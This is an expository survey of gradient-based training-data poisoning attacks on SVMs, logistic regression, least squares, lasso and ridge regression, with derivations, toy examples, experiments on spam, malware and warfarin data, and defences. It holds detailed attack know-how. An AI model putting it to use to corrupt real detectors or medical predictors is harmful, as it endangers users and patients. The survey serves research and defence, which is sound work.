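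In 2006, Laskov, Gehl and colleagues knew of no successful practical application of the method. Their paper, *Incremental Support Vector Learning*, redesigned its storage and arithmetic to make it 5 to 20 times faster. Six years later, Laskov, Biggio and Nelson used the same equations in an attack. Incremental training raises the dual variable of a new example that stays fixed, whereas the attacker moves an example that is already in the training data. In both cases the solution changes smoothly as long as no point switches sets, and Biggio and colleagues call this an equilibrium that lets the attacker predict the SVM's response.

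### Deriving the SVM gradient

Let $Q_{ij} = y_i y_j K(x_i, x_j)$, and let the subscript $s$ pick out the margin support vectors. Each of them satisfies $g_i = 0$, so the trained SVM obeys

$$\sum_j Q_{ij}\alpha_j + y_i b - 1 = 0 \;\;\text{for every margin vector } i, \qquad \sum_j y_j \alpha_j = 0.$$

Suppose that the poisoning point $x_c$ is an error support vector, as a mislabelled point deep inside the other class usually is. Its dual variable $\alpha_c$ then stays at $C$ when it moves a little. The other error vectors also stay at $C$ and the reserve points at $0$. Only the margin vectors' variables $\alpha_s$ and the offset $b$ can respond. Differentiating both conditions with respect to one feature $x_{cl}$ of the poisoning point gives

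$$Q_{ss}\frac{\partial \alpha_s}{\partial x_{cl}} + y_s\frac{\partial b}{\partial x_{cl}} + \alpha_c\frac{\partial Q_{sc}}{\partial x_{cl}} = 0, \qquad y_s^\top \frac{\partial \alpha_s}{\partial x_{cl}} = 0,$$

or, as a single linear system,

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & y_s^\top \\ y_s & Q_{ss}\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}\partial b/\partial x_{cl} \\ \partial \alpha_s/\partial x_{cl}\end{bmatrix} = -\alpha_c\begin{bmatrix}0 \\ \partial Q_{sc}/\partial x_{cl}\end{bmatrix}.$$

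This equation has the same form as the general derivation, with the matrix on the left in place of the Hessian and the right-hand side in place of the mixed derivatives. The matrix has one row for each margin vector plus one for the offset, regardless of the number of features. It is the same for every feature, so the attacker inverts it only once. It is also usually small. When Laskov and colleagues trained SVMs on 10,000 MNIST digits, about 5% of the training examples were support vectors of either kind with a linear kernel, and about 15% with an RBF kernel.

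Biggio and colleagues invert the matrix in blocks, which amounts to eliminating one unknown at a time. The first equation gives $\partial\alpha_s/\partial x_{cl}$ in terms of $\partial b/\partial x_{cl}$. Inserting this into the second equation leaves an equation for $\partial b/\partial x_{cl}$ alone. With $v = Q_{ss}^{-1}y_s$ and $\zeta = y_s^\top v$, the results are

$$\frac{\partial b}{\partial x_{cl}} = -\frac{\alpha_c}{\zeta}\,v^\top\frac{\partial Q_{sc}}{\partial x_{cl}}, \qquad \frac{\partial \alpha_s}{\partial x_{cl}} = -\alpha_c\left(Q_{ss}^{-1} - \frac{vv^\top}{\zeta}\right)\frac{\partial Q_{sc}}{\partial x_{cl}}.$$

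The attacker's objective is the hinge loss on the validation examples, $L = \sum_k (-g_k)_+$. The kink causes no trouble here, because the attacker can leave out every validation example whose loss is zero. For the others,

$$\frac{\partial g_k}{\partial x_{cl}} = Q_{ks}\frac{\partial \alpha_s}{\partial x_{cl}} + y_k\frac{\partial b}{\partial x_{cl}} + \alpha_c\frac{\partial Q_{kc}}{\partial x_{cl}}.$$

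The last term is the direct effect of the poisoning point, which does not vanish here because the SVM's score is a sum over training points. Substituting the two responses gives the gradient of the attack:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{cl}} = -\alpha_c\sum_{k:\,g_k<0}\left(M_k\frac{\partial Q_{sc}}{\partial x_{cl}} + \frac{\partial Q_{kc}}{\partial x_{cl}}\right), \qquad M_k = -Q_{ks}\left(Q_{ss}^{-1} - \frac{vv^\top}{\zeta}\right) - \frac{y_k v^\top}{\zeta}.$$

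(The 2012 paper prints this without the leading minus sign. Since $L$ adds up $-g_k$, an attacker who wants to raise the loss needs the sign.)

The derivation has a gap when $x_c$ is a margin support vector. The point's own equation, $y_c f(x_c) = 1$, then belongs to the system, and moving the point changes every kernel value in that equation, but the published system includes only the term with $\alpha_c$. *CAttackPoisoningSVM*, a later implementation of the attack by Biggio and Demontis, contains a disabled condition that would have returned a zero gradient for any point that is not an error vector. The active code returns a zero gradient only when $\alpha_c = 0$.

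### Why kernel derivatives are enough

Everything in the gradient except $\partial Q_{sc}/\partial x_{cl}$ and $\partial Q_{kc}/\partial x_{cl}$ is a number that the attacker can read off the trained SVM. The position of the poisoning point enters only through its kernel values with the margin vectors and the validation examples. To attack an SVM with a different kernel, the attacker changes one line of the calculation:

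- for the linear kernel, $\;\partial K(x_i, x_c)/\partial x_c = x_i$;
- for the RBF kernel, $\;\partial K(x_i, x_c)/\partial x_c = 2\gamma\,K(x_i, x_c)\,(x_i - x_c)$.

Earlier attacks on kernel methods built their harmful points in the kernel's feature space. An attacker can only submit inputs, such as emails or images, and there may be no input that corresponds to the computed point. The 2012 attack avoids this problem because its gradient is a direction in the input space, even when the boundary is curved.

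With the linear kernel, the gradient is a weighted sum of margin vectors and validation examples. It does not depend on where $x_c$ is, as long as $x_c$ remains an error vector, the three sets stay the same, and the same validation examples have a positive loss. With the RBF kernel, the gradient moves $x_c$ towards some examples and away from others, and examples far from $x_c$ have almost no influence.

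### A small example

Consider a linear SVM in the plane with $C = 1$. The clean data are two points of class $1$, at $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, and one of class $-1$, at $(-2, 0)$. The attacker adds a point at $(t, 0)$ with label $-1$ to raise the hinge loss on a validation point of class $1$ at $(0.5, 0)$. Without the attack this loss is $1/3$.

With the poisoning point at $t = 0$, training gives $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = 0$. Both clean points of class $1$ have a score of exactly 1 and are margin vectors, with dual variables of $1/2$ each. The poisoning point has a score of 0, so it is an error vector with $\alpha_c = 1$. The clean point of class $-1$ has a score of $-2$ and is a reserve point. The validation point has a score of 0.5 and a loss of 0.5.

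The two margin vectors are perpendicular, so $Q_{ss}$ has 2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This gives $v = (1/2, 1/2)$ and $\zeta = 1$. Moving the poisoning point to the right changes both entries of $Q_{sc}$ at a rate of $-1$, so

$$\frac{\partial b}{\partial t} = -\left(\tfrac12\cdot(-1) + \tfrac12\cdot(-1)\right) = 1, \qquad \frac{\partial \alpha_s}{\partial t} = (0, 0).$$

For the validation point, $\partial Q_{kc}/\partial t = -0.5$, so $g_k$ rises at a rate of $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ and the loss falls at the same rate. To increase the loss, the attacker should move the attack point to the left, towards the class whose label it carries.

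Solving the training problem for other values of $t$ shows how far this advice holds:

| Position $t$ | Set of the poisoning point | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| below $-2$ | reserve | $1/3$ |
| $-2$ to $-0.41$ | margin | $1/(1-t)$, rising from $1/3$ to $0.71$ |
| $-0.41$ to $1/3$ | error | $(1-t)/2$, falling from $0.71$ to $1/3$ |
| $1/3$ to $10/3$ | error | $1/3$ |

The loss peaks at $t = 1 - \sqrt{2}$, or about $-0.41$, where the poisoning point changes from an error vector to a margin vector. An attacker who moves left from $0$ in steps of 0.1 stops next to the peak, with a loss of 0.70. Extrapolating from the gradient gives a loss of 1.75 for a single step of 2.5, but that step turns the poisoning point into a reserve point, and the loss is actually $1/3$, the same as without the attack.

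In the last row, the clean point of class $-1$ is now on the margin too. Three margin vectors that do not lie on one line fix a linear boundary in the plane, so the poisoning point cannot shift it, although it still has $\alpha_c = 1$. A search that started there would have a zero gradient. MNIST images have 784 features, so 100 training examples cannot fix the boundary this way. The block formula fails for this row, because three vectors in two dimensions make $Q_{ss}$ singular even though the full system has a solution. Biggio and Demontis add $10^{-9}$ to the diagonal of the full matrix before inverting it, a precaution known as damping.

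### Reserve points, small steps and distant points

The gradient has $\alpha_c$ as a factor, so the attacker must choose the starting point carefully. A reserve point has $\alpha_c = 0$, so its gradient is zero and the search stops. Biggio and colleagues start from a mislabelled copy of a training example, which normally lies well on the wrong side of the boundary. They warn that a point too close to the class whose label it carries may become a reserve point during the search.

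A change in any of the sets is less obvious to the attacker, because the formula still gives a number. That number is correct up to the change but may have the wrong sign beyond it, as in the example at $t = -0.41$. Cauwenberghs and Poggio could calculate the exact distance to the next change because every quantity changes linearly as one dual variable grows. With a nonlinear kernel, the quantities follow curves as the poisoning point moves, so the distance is hard to find. Biggio and colleagues therefore normalize the gradient and take small steps of fixed length. They rejected line search because re-solving the SVM after a long step could take too much computation.

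After each small step, the attack updates the solution with the incremental method instead of training from scratch. This is fast when few points change sets. Laskov and colleagues note that the number of set changes needed to learn one example can grow exponentially in the worst case. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, a 2014 chapter, presents the attack again and also allows full retraining at each step if the attacker has enough computing power.

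With a linear kernel, the validation loss can keep rising as the attack point moves outwards, in which case only a limit on the features ends the search. Biggio and colleagues describe the validation-error surface as unbounded for this kernel, so they stop the search when the point strays too far from the training data. Strictly, the loss is bounded because the trained weights are. The learner can always choose $w = 0$ and $b = 0$, which gives an objective value of $C(n+1)$ with $n$ clean examples and one attack point, so $\frac12\lVert w\rVert^2$ can never exceed $C(n+1)$ after training. With an RBF kernel, the kernel values of a distant point are almost zero, so moving it further away gains nothing.

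### Experiments on artificial data and digits

Biggio and colleagues first drew two classes of points in the plane from Gaussian distributions centred at $(-1.5, 0)$ and $(1.5, 0)$, with a variance of 0.6 in each direction. Each class had 25 training and 500 validation points, and $C$ was 1. Because the data were two-dimensional, they could check the search by retraining the SVM with the poisoning point at each position in a square around the data and mapping the resulting error. With the linear kernel, the search ended at a corner of the box they had set, from $-4$ to $4$ in each direction. With the RBF kernel, it stopped at a local maximum of the hinge loss, which was also the position with the highest classification error in the area.

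The maps also showed that the hinge loss follows the classification error closely. This matters because the attacker wants wrong predictions, but their number changes in jumps and has no useful gradient.

For real data, they used the MNIST digit pairs 7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0. They trained a linear SVM on 100 images, gave the attacker 500 validation images and measured the damage on about 2,000 test images per digit. In the runs they show, one poisoning point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The search starts from a mislabelled copy, and the lower figures already include its effect, so the increase comes from moving the point and far exceeds the harm from a random label flip alone.

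The finished images are blurred mixtures of the two digits. The lower part of a 7 labelled as 1 straightens, the lower part of a 9 labelled as 8 becomes rounder, and a ring of noise appears around a 4 labelled as 0. The points move towards the class they are labelled as, as in the small example above.

These single-point results are favourable cases, since *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) reports that each is the best of five searches from different starting points. When the researchers injected several points one after another, without restarts, and averaged over random training sets, the attacker needed 4–6% of the training data to reach the same error of 15–20%. An attacker with full knowledge can also restart five times and keep the best result, so the single-point runs show what is possible, but the averages are a better guide to what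 a typical search achieves.

The averaged results still varied widely from run to run, which Biggio and colleagues attributed to the small training and validation sets. The small training set also makes the attack look more effective, since one point among 100 is about 1% of the data. They did not test whether a single point could do comparable damage to an SVM trained on thousands of images.

The attack did less damage in a later demonstration. SecML's *Poisoning Attacks against Machine Learning models*, a tutorial for a Python library that includes the attack, adds 20 poisoning points to 100 training points in the plane and uses an RBF kernel. Test accuracy falls from 94% to 88%, although the attacker controls a sixth of the training data. The data and kernel differ from those of the digit experiments, so the results are not directly comparable, but they show that the damage depends heavily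 on the problem.

### What the attacker had to control

In all of the 2012 experiments, the attacker has the learner's actual training data, which Biggio and colleagues call generally unrealistic. A real attacker could use surrogate data instead. The 2014 chapter gives the example of someone who records network traffic to imitate an intrusion detector's data, but leaves testing this approach to future work. Demontis, Melis and colleagues later studied when points optimised against a surrogate also harm a different model, in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018). They found that the outcome depends mainly on the target's inherent vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity.

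The attacker also chooses the label of the poisoning point, which is a strong assumption. A spam filter, for instance, takes its labels from its users, and a spammer can send them any message but cannot make them mark it as legitimate. The poisoning message would have to harm the filter and also persuade users to give it the wrong label, and the method has no constraint for the second requirement.

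Another difficulty is turning the computed point into a real input. This is easy for digits, because their features are the pixels of the image. In a spam filter, the features may be rounded and normalised word counts, so the attacker has to find an email whose features match the computed point. Biggio and colleagues left this problem open. They also suggested moving several poisoning points together instead of one at a time.

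As a defence, the 2014 chapter proposes replacing the hinge loss with a bounded one, such as the ramp loss, which stops growing once a point is far enough on the wrong side of the boundary. This would limit how much a single mislabelled point could shift the boundary. But a bounded loss makes the SVM's training problem non-convex, and therefore harder to solve.

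## From 2015: logistic, linear and sparse regression

The 2012 derivation depends on how an SVM sorts its training points into three sets. In 2015, Mei and Zhu gave a general method for convex learners and applied it to logistic regression, least squares and the SVM itself. Other researchers extended the method to the lasso, whose penalty has a kink, and to models that predict numbers instead of classes. By 2021, there was evidence that an attacker can do about as much damage to a linear classifier without using the gradient.

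### A recipe for convex learners

The attacker in Mei and Zhu's experiments edits the existing training data instead of adding points. This attacker has a target model in mind, with weights $w_{\text{t}}$, and wants the learner to arrive at it after edits that are as small as possible. If $X_0$ holds the original features and $X$ the edited ones, the attacker solves

$$\min_X\; \underbrace{\tfrac12\lVert w^* - w_{\text{t}}\rVert^2}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{\tau}{2}\lVert X - X_0\rVert^2}_{\text{effort}},$$

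where $\tau$ is the price of an edit. The edits must be continuous, so the recipe covers features and numerical responses but not class labels. The training problem must be convex and regular, which ensures that the learner's solution satisfies the KKT conditions.

Suppose that the learner minimises $\mathcal{L}(D, w)$ subject to inequality constraints $g_i(w) \le 0$ and equality constraints $h_j(w) = 0$, with multipliers $\lambda_i$ and $\nu_j$. The equations among the KKT conditions form one system:

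$$F(D, w, \lambda, \nu) = \begin{bmatrix} \nabla_w\bigl(\mathcal{L} + \lambda^\top g + \nu^\top h\bigr) \\ \lambda_i\, g_i(w) \;\text{ for every } i \\ h(w) \end{bmatrix} = 0.$$

It has as many equations as unknowns, so the implicit function theorem applies if the matrix of derivatives is invertible:

$$\frac{\partial (w, \lambda, \nu)}{\partial D} = -\begin{bmatrix} \dfrac{\partial F}{\partial w} & \dfrac{\partial F}{\partial \lambda} & \dfrac{\partial F}{\partial \nu}\end{bmatrix}^{-1} \frac{\partial F}{\partial D}.$$

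The top rows of the result, one for each parameter, are the response Jacobian. The other rows tell the attacker how the multipliers change.

The system leaves out the inequalities $g_i \le 0$ and $\lambda_i \ge 0$. This does no harm as long as every constraint either has slack or pushes with a positive multiplier, because a small edit cannot then violate either inequality. For example, let a learner minimise $(w - x)^2$ subject to $w \le 2$, where $x$ is the data. The system is $2(w - x) + \lambda = 0$ and $\lambda(w - 2) = 0$, and its matrix of derivatives is

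$$\begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ \lambda & w - 2 \end{bmatrix}.$$

At $x = 1$ the constraint has slack and the formula gives $dw/dx = 1$. At $x = 3$ the constraint holds $w$ at 2, so $dw/dx = 0$ and $d\lambda/dx = 2$. At $x = 2$ both $\lambda$ and $w - 2$ are zero, so the bottom row of the matrix is zero and the matrix has no inverse. There, $dw/dx$ jumps from 1 to 0. The same problem occurs in an SVM whenever a training point moves from one set to another.

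### The logistic regression gradient

Logistic regression has no constraints, so only the stationarity condition remains. Write $s_i = \sigma(y_i(w^\top x_i + b))$ for the probability that the model gives to the label of example $i$. Training minimises $-\sum_i \log s_i + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the condition for the weights stated earlier and a second one for the offset:

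$$-\sum_i (1-s_i)\,y_i x_i + \mu w = 0, \qquad -\sum_i (1-s_i)\,y_i = 0.$$

Each example pulls on the weights in proportion to $1 - s_i$, the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. The derivative of $\sigma(a)$ is $\sigma(a)(1-\sigma(a))$, so differentiating $-(1-s_i)y_i$ with respect to the score $w^\top x_i + b$ gives $\rho_i = s_i(1-s_i)$, because $y_i^2 = 1$. The Hessian for the weights and the offset together is therefore

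$$H = \begin{bmatrix} \sum_i \rho_i x_i x_i^\top + \mu I & \sum_i \rho_i x_i \\ \sum_i \rho_i x_i^\top & \sum_i \rho_i \end{bmatrix}.$$

Now the attacker moves example $c$. Its features enter its pull twice, as the factor $x_c$ and inside $s_c$, so the product rule gives two terms:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_c}\Bigl[-(1-s_c)\,y_c x_c\Bigr] = -(1-s_c)\,y_c I + \rho_c\, x_c w^\top.$$

The corresponding derivative for the offset equation is $\rho_c w^\top$. The response is

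$$\begin{bmatrix} \partial w/\partial x_c \\ \partial b/\partial x_c \end{bmatrix} = -H^{-1}\begin{bmatrix} \rho_c\, x_c w^\top - (1-s_c)\,y_c I \\ \rho_c\, w^\top \end{bmatrix}.$$

(Mei and Zhu omit the equation for $b$, and their Hessian has $\lambda$, the symbol they use for the price of effort, where it should have $\mu$.)

If the model classifies the example correctly with high confidence, $s_c$ is close to 1 and both terms almost vanish. The example then behaves much like a reserve point of an SVM, except that its influence never quite reaches zero. If the model misclassifies the example with high confidence, $s_c$ and $\rho_c$ are close to 0 and the response is roughly $H^{-1}$ times $y_c$. Moving the example then changes the direction of its pull but barely changes the strength.

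An attacker who edits the whole data set does not need a separate matrix calculation for every example. Let $u$ be the solution of $Hu = (w - w_{\text{t}},\, 0)$, with $u_w$ its part for the weights and $u_b$ its part for the offset. The gradient of the risk with respect to example $i$ is then

$$(1-s_i)\,y_i\,u_w - \rho_i\,(x_i^\top u_w + u_b)\,w,$$

and the effort adds $\tau(x_i - x_{i,0})$, where $x_{i,0}$ is the example before the attack.

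A model with one weight and no offset is enough to check the formula. Take $\mu = 1$, clean examples at 1 and 2 with label $1$, and a poisoning point at $x_c = 1$ with label $-1$. A numerical solver finds $w^* = 0.410$. At this weight the Hessian is 2.329 and the mixed derivative is $0.240 \times 0.410 + 0.601 = 0.699$, so the response is $-0.699/2.329 = -0.300$. For $x_c = 1.1$, the formula predicts a weight of 0.380, and retraining gives the same value.

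Mei and Zhu tested the attack on Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails with 57 features that record how often certain words and characters occur. Their attacker wanted the spam filter to ignore the word "credit", which is a useful sign of spam. They obtained the target weights by setting the "credit" feature to zero in every email and training on the result, and they used this edited data set as the baseline. The gradient attack also brought the risk to zero, with an effort of 232 compared with 390 for the baseline. It lowered the "credit" feature in spam and raised it in legitimate mail. Because the baseline isn't designed to keep the edits small, the comparison doesn't measure how close the attack comes to the least possible effort.

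### What the SVM version leaves out

The 2012 attack solves a linear system for the changes in the dual variables. Mei and Zhu take a shortcut. They start from the KKT condition $w = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$ and differentiate it with the dual variables held fixed, which gives

$$\frac{\partial w_j}{\partial x_{ij}} = \alpha_i y_i.$$

No matrix needs inverting, but the dual variables depend on the data too. The full derivative is

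$$\frac{\partial w}{\partial x_{ij}} = \alpha_i y_i\, e_j + \sum_k \frac{\partial \alpha_k}{\partial x_{ij}}\, y_k x_k,$$

where $e_j$ has a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. The shortcut drops the sum, which describes how the margin support vectors adjust to stay on the edge of the margin.

Omitting the sum can reverse the sign of the derivative. In the small SVM example of the previous section, the clean points of class $1$ are at $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and the poisoning point is at $(t, 0)$ with label $-1$. At $t = -1$, the poisoning point is a margin vector with $\alpha_c = 1/2$, and the first weight is $2/(1-t) = 1$. Moving the point to the right narrows the gap between the classes, so the first weight grows at a rate of $1/2$, whereas the shortcut gives a rate of $-1/2$.

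The shortcut can also fail for an error vector, even though that point's own dual variable is fixed. If the attacker moves the point upwards from $(0, 0)$, the second weight stays at zero, because the two clean points are both on the edge of the margin and one is directly above the other. The shortcut wrongly predicts that the weight falls at a rate of 1.

The shortcut still worked in the experiment. Mei and Zhu used data on 1,600 wines, each with 11 measured properties and a label for good or poor quality. Their attacker tried to make alcohol look like the only property that matters. The attack reached this target with an effort of 370, while a naive attack, which moved each wine to the nearest point where the target model has no hinge loss, needed 515. An approximate gradient can be good enough for descent, especially when the learner retrains after every step, but a search that follows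 one may stop away from the optimum. The claim of optimality in their paper's title is therefore less well supported for the SVM than for logistic regression.

### Least squares and the shape of the effort

Ordinary least squares needs no search if the attacker changes only the responses $y$. The trained weights are $w^* = Ay$ with $A = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top$, so adding a vector $\delta$ to the responses changes the weights by exactly $A\delta$. Suppose that the attacker wants to bring the weight $w_1$ to zero, and let $a$ be the corresponding row of $A$, written as a column. The changes must satisfy $a^\top\delta = -w_1$, and the best choice depends on how the attacker measures effort:

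- If effort is the sum of squared changes (an L2 measure), the solution is $\delta = -\dfrac{w_1}{a^\top a}\,a$, which changes every response in proportion to its influence on $w_1$.
- If effort is the sum of absolute changes (an L1 measure), the attacker changes only the response with the largest $|a_k|$, by $-w_1/a_k$. Any unit of change spent on another response would move the weight less.

Mei and Zhu tried both on the number of days per year that Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen, from 1900 to 2000. A line fitted to these 101 values falls by about 0.1 days a year, which indicates warming. The attacker wants a flat line. For a line fitted to years $t_i$ with mean $\bar t$, the influence of each year is $a_i = (t_i - \bar t)/\sum_j (t_j - \bar t)^2$, so the L2 solution simplifies to $\delta_i = -w_1(t_i - \bar t)$. With a slope of $-0.1$, this subtracts 5 days from the 1900 value, adds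 5 days to the 2000 value, and changes the values between in proportion to their distance from the mean year. The L1 solution leaves the first 100 values unchanged and adds about 172 days to the last.

The total change is smaller under L1, at 172 days compared with 255, but an analyst who plots the data would notice it at once. As a defence, Mei and Zhu therefore suggest working out which parts of the data an optimal attacker would change and having people examine them. This works better against the L1 attack, because the other attack moves no single year by more than five days and so leaves no obvious value to examine.

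### The lasso and its kink

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues attacked the lasso, ridge regression and the elastic net in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (2015). The lasso is linear regression with a penalty on the absolute weights, $\mu\sum_k |w_k|$. This penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, so the lasso also selects features. Ridge regression penalizes the squared weights instead and rarely sets any to zero. The elastic net mixes the two penalties, with a share $\rho$ of the absolute penalty and $1 - \rho$ of the squared one.

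The absolute value has no derivative at zero, which is where the lasso puts many of its weights. The stationarity condition therefore uses a subgradient $r_k$, which is the sign of $w_k$ if the weight is nonzero and may be any number from $-1$ to $1$ if the weight is zero:

$$\frac1n\sum_i \bigl(f(x_i) - y_i\bigr)x_{ik} + \mu r_k = 0 \quad\text{for every feature } k.$$

Xiao and colleagues point out that once the model is trained, everything else in this equation is known, so it determines $r_k$ and the attacker doesn't have to try every permitted value.

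Suppose a learner with one weight minimises $\frac12(w - x)^2 + |w|$. The solution is $w = 0$ for $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, and $w = x - 1$ for larger $x$. At $x = 0.5$ the condition $w - x + r = 0$ gives $r = 0.5$. If $x$ rises to 0.6, $r$ rises to 0.6 and the weight stays at zero. A zero weight doesn't change until its $r_k$ reaches $1$ or $-1$, so its response is zero. A nonzero weight keeps its sign under small changes, so its $r_k$ is constant and its derivative is zero when the attacker differentiates the condition.

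It follows that the attacker should differentiate only over the set $A$ of selected features, those with nonzero weights. Write $S$ for the average of $x_i x_i^\top$ and $\bar x$ for the average of $x_i$ over the poisoned training set. The linear system is

$$\begin{bmatrix} S_{AA} + \mu q I & \bar x_A \\ \bar x_A^\top & 1 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}\partial w_A/\partial x_c \\ \partial b/\partial x_c\end{bmatrix} = -\frac1n\begin{bmatrix} (x_c)_A\, w^\top + (f(x_c) - y_c)\,I_A \\ w^\top \end{bmatrix},$$

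where $I_A$ contains the rows of the identity matrix for the selected features. The number $q$ is 0 for the lasso and $1-\rho$ for the elastic net. Ridge regression has $q = 1$ and keeps all the features.

Xiao and colleagues print this system without the restriction to $A$. Taken literally, their version lets the zero weights of a lasso respond as if there were no penalty. In the one-weight example, it gives a response of 1 at $x = 0.5$, where the true response is 0.

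The correct gradient is less useful to an attacker who wants to change which features the lasso selects. If feature $k$ is not selected, then $w_k = 0$ and column $k$ of the right-hand side is zero. The gradient with respect to that feature of the poisoning point is therefore zero, even if a larger change would make the lasso select it. The unrestricted system gives a nonzero value for such features, which is wrong as a derivative but may be useful as a search direction.

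### Poisoning a malware detector

Xiao and colleagues tested their attack on a detector of malicious PDF files. Each feature was the number of times one of 114 keywords occurred in the file. They capped the counts at 20, because an attacker who could add unlimited keywords could have unlimited influence on the training. They trained on 300 files, tested on 5,000, and averaged the results over five random draws from a collection of about 12,000 files.

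Their attacker maximised the learner's own regularised loss on the clean training data, so it didn't need a separate validation set. The search started each retraining from the previous solution to save time. For features that must be whole numbers, they suggest using the gradient only as a guide. The attacker changes the features with the largest gradient entries one at a time, tries each resulting point, and keeps the best.

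Adding 75 poisoning points, a fifth of the enlarged training set, raised the lasso's error from 2% to 20%. The errors of ridge regression and the elastic net rose slightly less. Adding copies of random training files with flipped labels raised the errors far less.

They also measured how closely the features selected after poisoning matched the original selection. They used Kuncheva's index, which is $(rd - k^2)/(k(d-k))$ for two sets of $k$ features out of $d$ with $r$ in common. It is 1 if the sets are identical and about 0 if they overlap as much as expected by chance. With $k = 30$ and $d = 114$, chance gives about 8 shared features, and 20 shared features would score 0.55. For the lasso and the elastic net, the index fell quickly towards zero, and less than 5% of poisoned data was enough to make the lasso's selection look almost random.

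An index near zero means that the new feature selection has little to do with the old one, so the experiment shows that the attacker can disrupt the selection. Xiao and colleagues did not test whether the attack could produce a particular selection, which is harder, so the experiment does not support their conclusion that the attacker can control feature selection almost at will.

Ridge regression held up best, perhaps because it spreads its weight over more features. Many practitioners regard the lasso as robust. Xiao and colleagues reconcile this with their result by distinguishing random noise, whose effect the lasso reduces by relying on few features, from poisoning, which pushes the data systematically in one direction.

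The attack worked about equally well when the attacker had only surrogate data. But this data came from the same collection as the real training set, which is close to the best an attacker without access could hope for. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020), a theoretical study that also considers feature selection, shows that attackers who see the training data can be more powerful than those who do not. One experiment with well-matched surrogates is therefore weak evidence that keeping the training data secret offers no protection.

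### A general method for kinks

The lasso penalty, the hinge loss and inequality constraints are all piecewise linear functions applied to smooth ones. Solla and Royset (2026), in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem*, treat this whole class. They allow the inner problem to have several solutions and optimistically assume that the follower (in a poisoning attack, the learner) picks the one the leader (the attacker) prefers.

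They add a small squared penalty on the parameters to the inner problem, which makes the solution unique, and replace the piecewise linear part with a smoothed version, its Moreau envelope, which rounds off the kinks. In the one-weight example, we could replace $|w|$ by $5w^2$ within 0.1 of zero and by $|w| - 0.05$ elsewhere. At $x = 0.5$ the response is then $1/11$ instead of 0, so a feature that the lasso would ignore now contributes slightly to the gradient. Shrinking the rounded region moves the response back towards zero.

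With both changes, the gradient formula holds at almost every choice of the leader. Near a former kink, the gradient can still be a poor guide because it may point in very different directions on the two sides. Solla and Royset therefore compute gradients at many random points around the current one and look for the shortest vector among their weighted averages. If this vector is nearly zero, the current point is approximately stationary, and the algorithm reduces the smoothing. Otherwise, the algorithm steps in the direction opposite to the vector, since the leader in their formulation minimises.

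They prove that the search converges to stationary points of the original problem if the inner solution is stable near the limit. However, each step needs more samples than the number of variables the leader controls. An attacker who optimises one MNIST image of 784 pixels would therefore need at least 785 training runs per step, as many as with finite differences.

### Attacks on numerical predictions

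In regression the response $y_c$ is continuous, so the attacker can optimise it along with the features. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues added this to the attack on the lasso and ridge regression in *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018). It requires the derivative of the training gradient with respect to $y_c$, which is $-x_c/n$ for the weights and $-1/n$ for the offset if the loss is half the mean squared error. They scaled the responses to between 0 and 1, and tried two starting points for the poisoned ones, $1 - y$ and $1 - y$ rounded to 0 or 1. The attacker's objective was either the loss on the clean training data, as in Xiao and colleagues' attack, or the loss on a separate validation set.

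They tested the combinations on house prices, interest rates on loans, and doses of the blood thinner warfarin, with 1,400 records from each data set. In the best case the attack raised the mean squared error to 155.7 times that of the clean model, and to 6.83 times what their adaptation of the earlier attack achieved. The second figure comes from the lasso on house prices with 20% poisoned data:

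| Starting response | Attacker optimises | Objective | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1-y$ | features | training loss | 0.054 |
| rounded $1-y$ | features | training loss | 0.172 |
| $1-y$ | features and response | training loss | 0.052 |
| rounded $1-y$ | features and response | training loss | 0.172 |
| $1-y$ | features and response | validation loss | 0.369 |

In this table, optimising the response gains nothing when the attacker uses the training loss, though Jagielski and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to it. The big improvement comes with the validation loss. The house data have 275 features and fewer than 500 training records, so the training loss is probably a poor guide to the error on new houses. On the loan data, the best combination beat the earlier attack by only about 40%.

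For the warfarin data, they expressed the errors as changes in dose. With 20% poisoned data, the lasso's predicted dose changed by at least 93% for three quarters of the patients and by at least 139% for half of them. Even with 8%, it changed by 75% for half of the patients.

The gradient pushes the response of a poisoning point away from the original regression line, and the most effective points ended up near the corners of the allowed region. Jagielski and colleagues therefore built a faster statistical attack. It draws random points from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as the training data, rounds each feature to 0 or 1, and sets the response to whichever extreme gives the larger loss. On the house data this took about a tenth of a second, whereas the gradient attack took 337 seconds against ridge regression and 408 against the lasso. The statistical attack usually did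 less damage than the gradient attack, but it did 11% more against the lasso on the loan data.

Their defence, TRIM, repeatedly fits the model to the points with the smallest errors and discards the rest. It kept the error within 1% of the clean model's in most experiments, though it needs to know how many points the attacker added. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, reported that on 26 data sets another defence withstood both the earlier attacks and a new one of their own.

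### A dispute about the objective

Wen and colleagues argued that an attacker on regression should instead maximise the loss on the whole poisoned training set, including the poisoning points. They call this dispersion. With 20% poisoned data, they report errors 1.2 to 4.0 times those of Jagielski and colleagues' attack, depending on the data set, with the largest gain on a bike-sharing data set.

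As they describe it, the gain is in the model's error on the training set, which is close to the quantity their attack maximises. The model's predictions on other data need not get worse. For example, the earlier learner summarises 1, 2 and 6 by their mean, 3. If an attacker adds 103 and $-97$, the sum of squared errors rises from 14 to 20,014, which makes the attack powerful by the dispersion measure, but the mean is still 3, so the model is unchanged.

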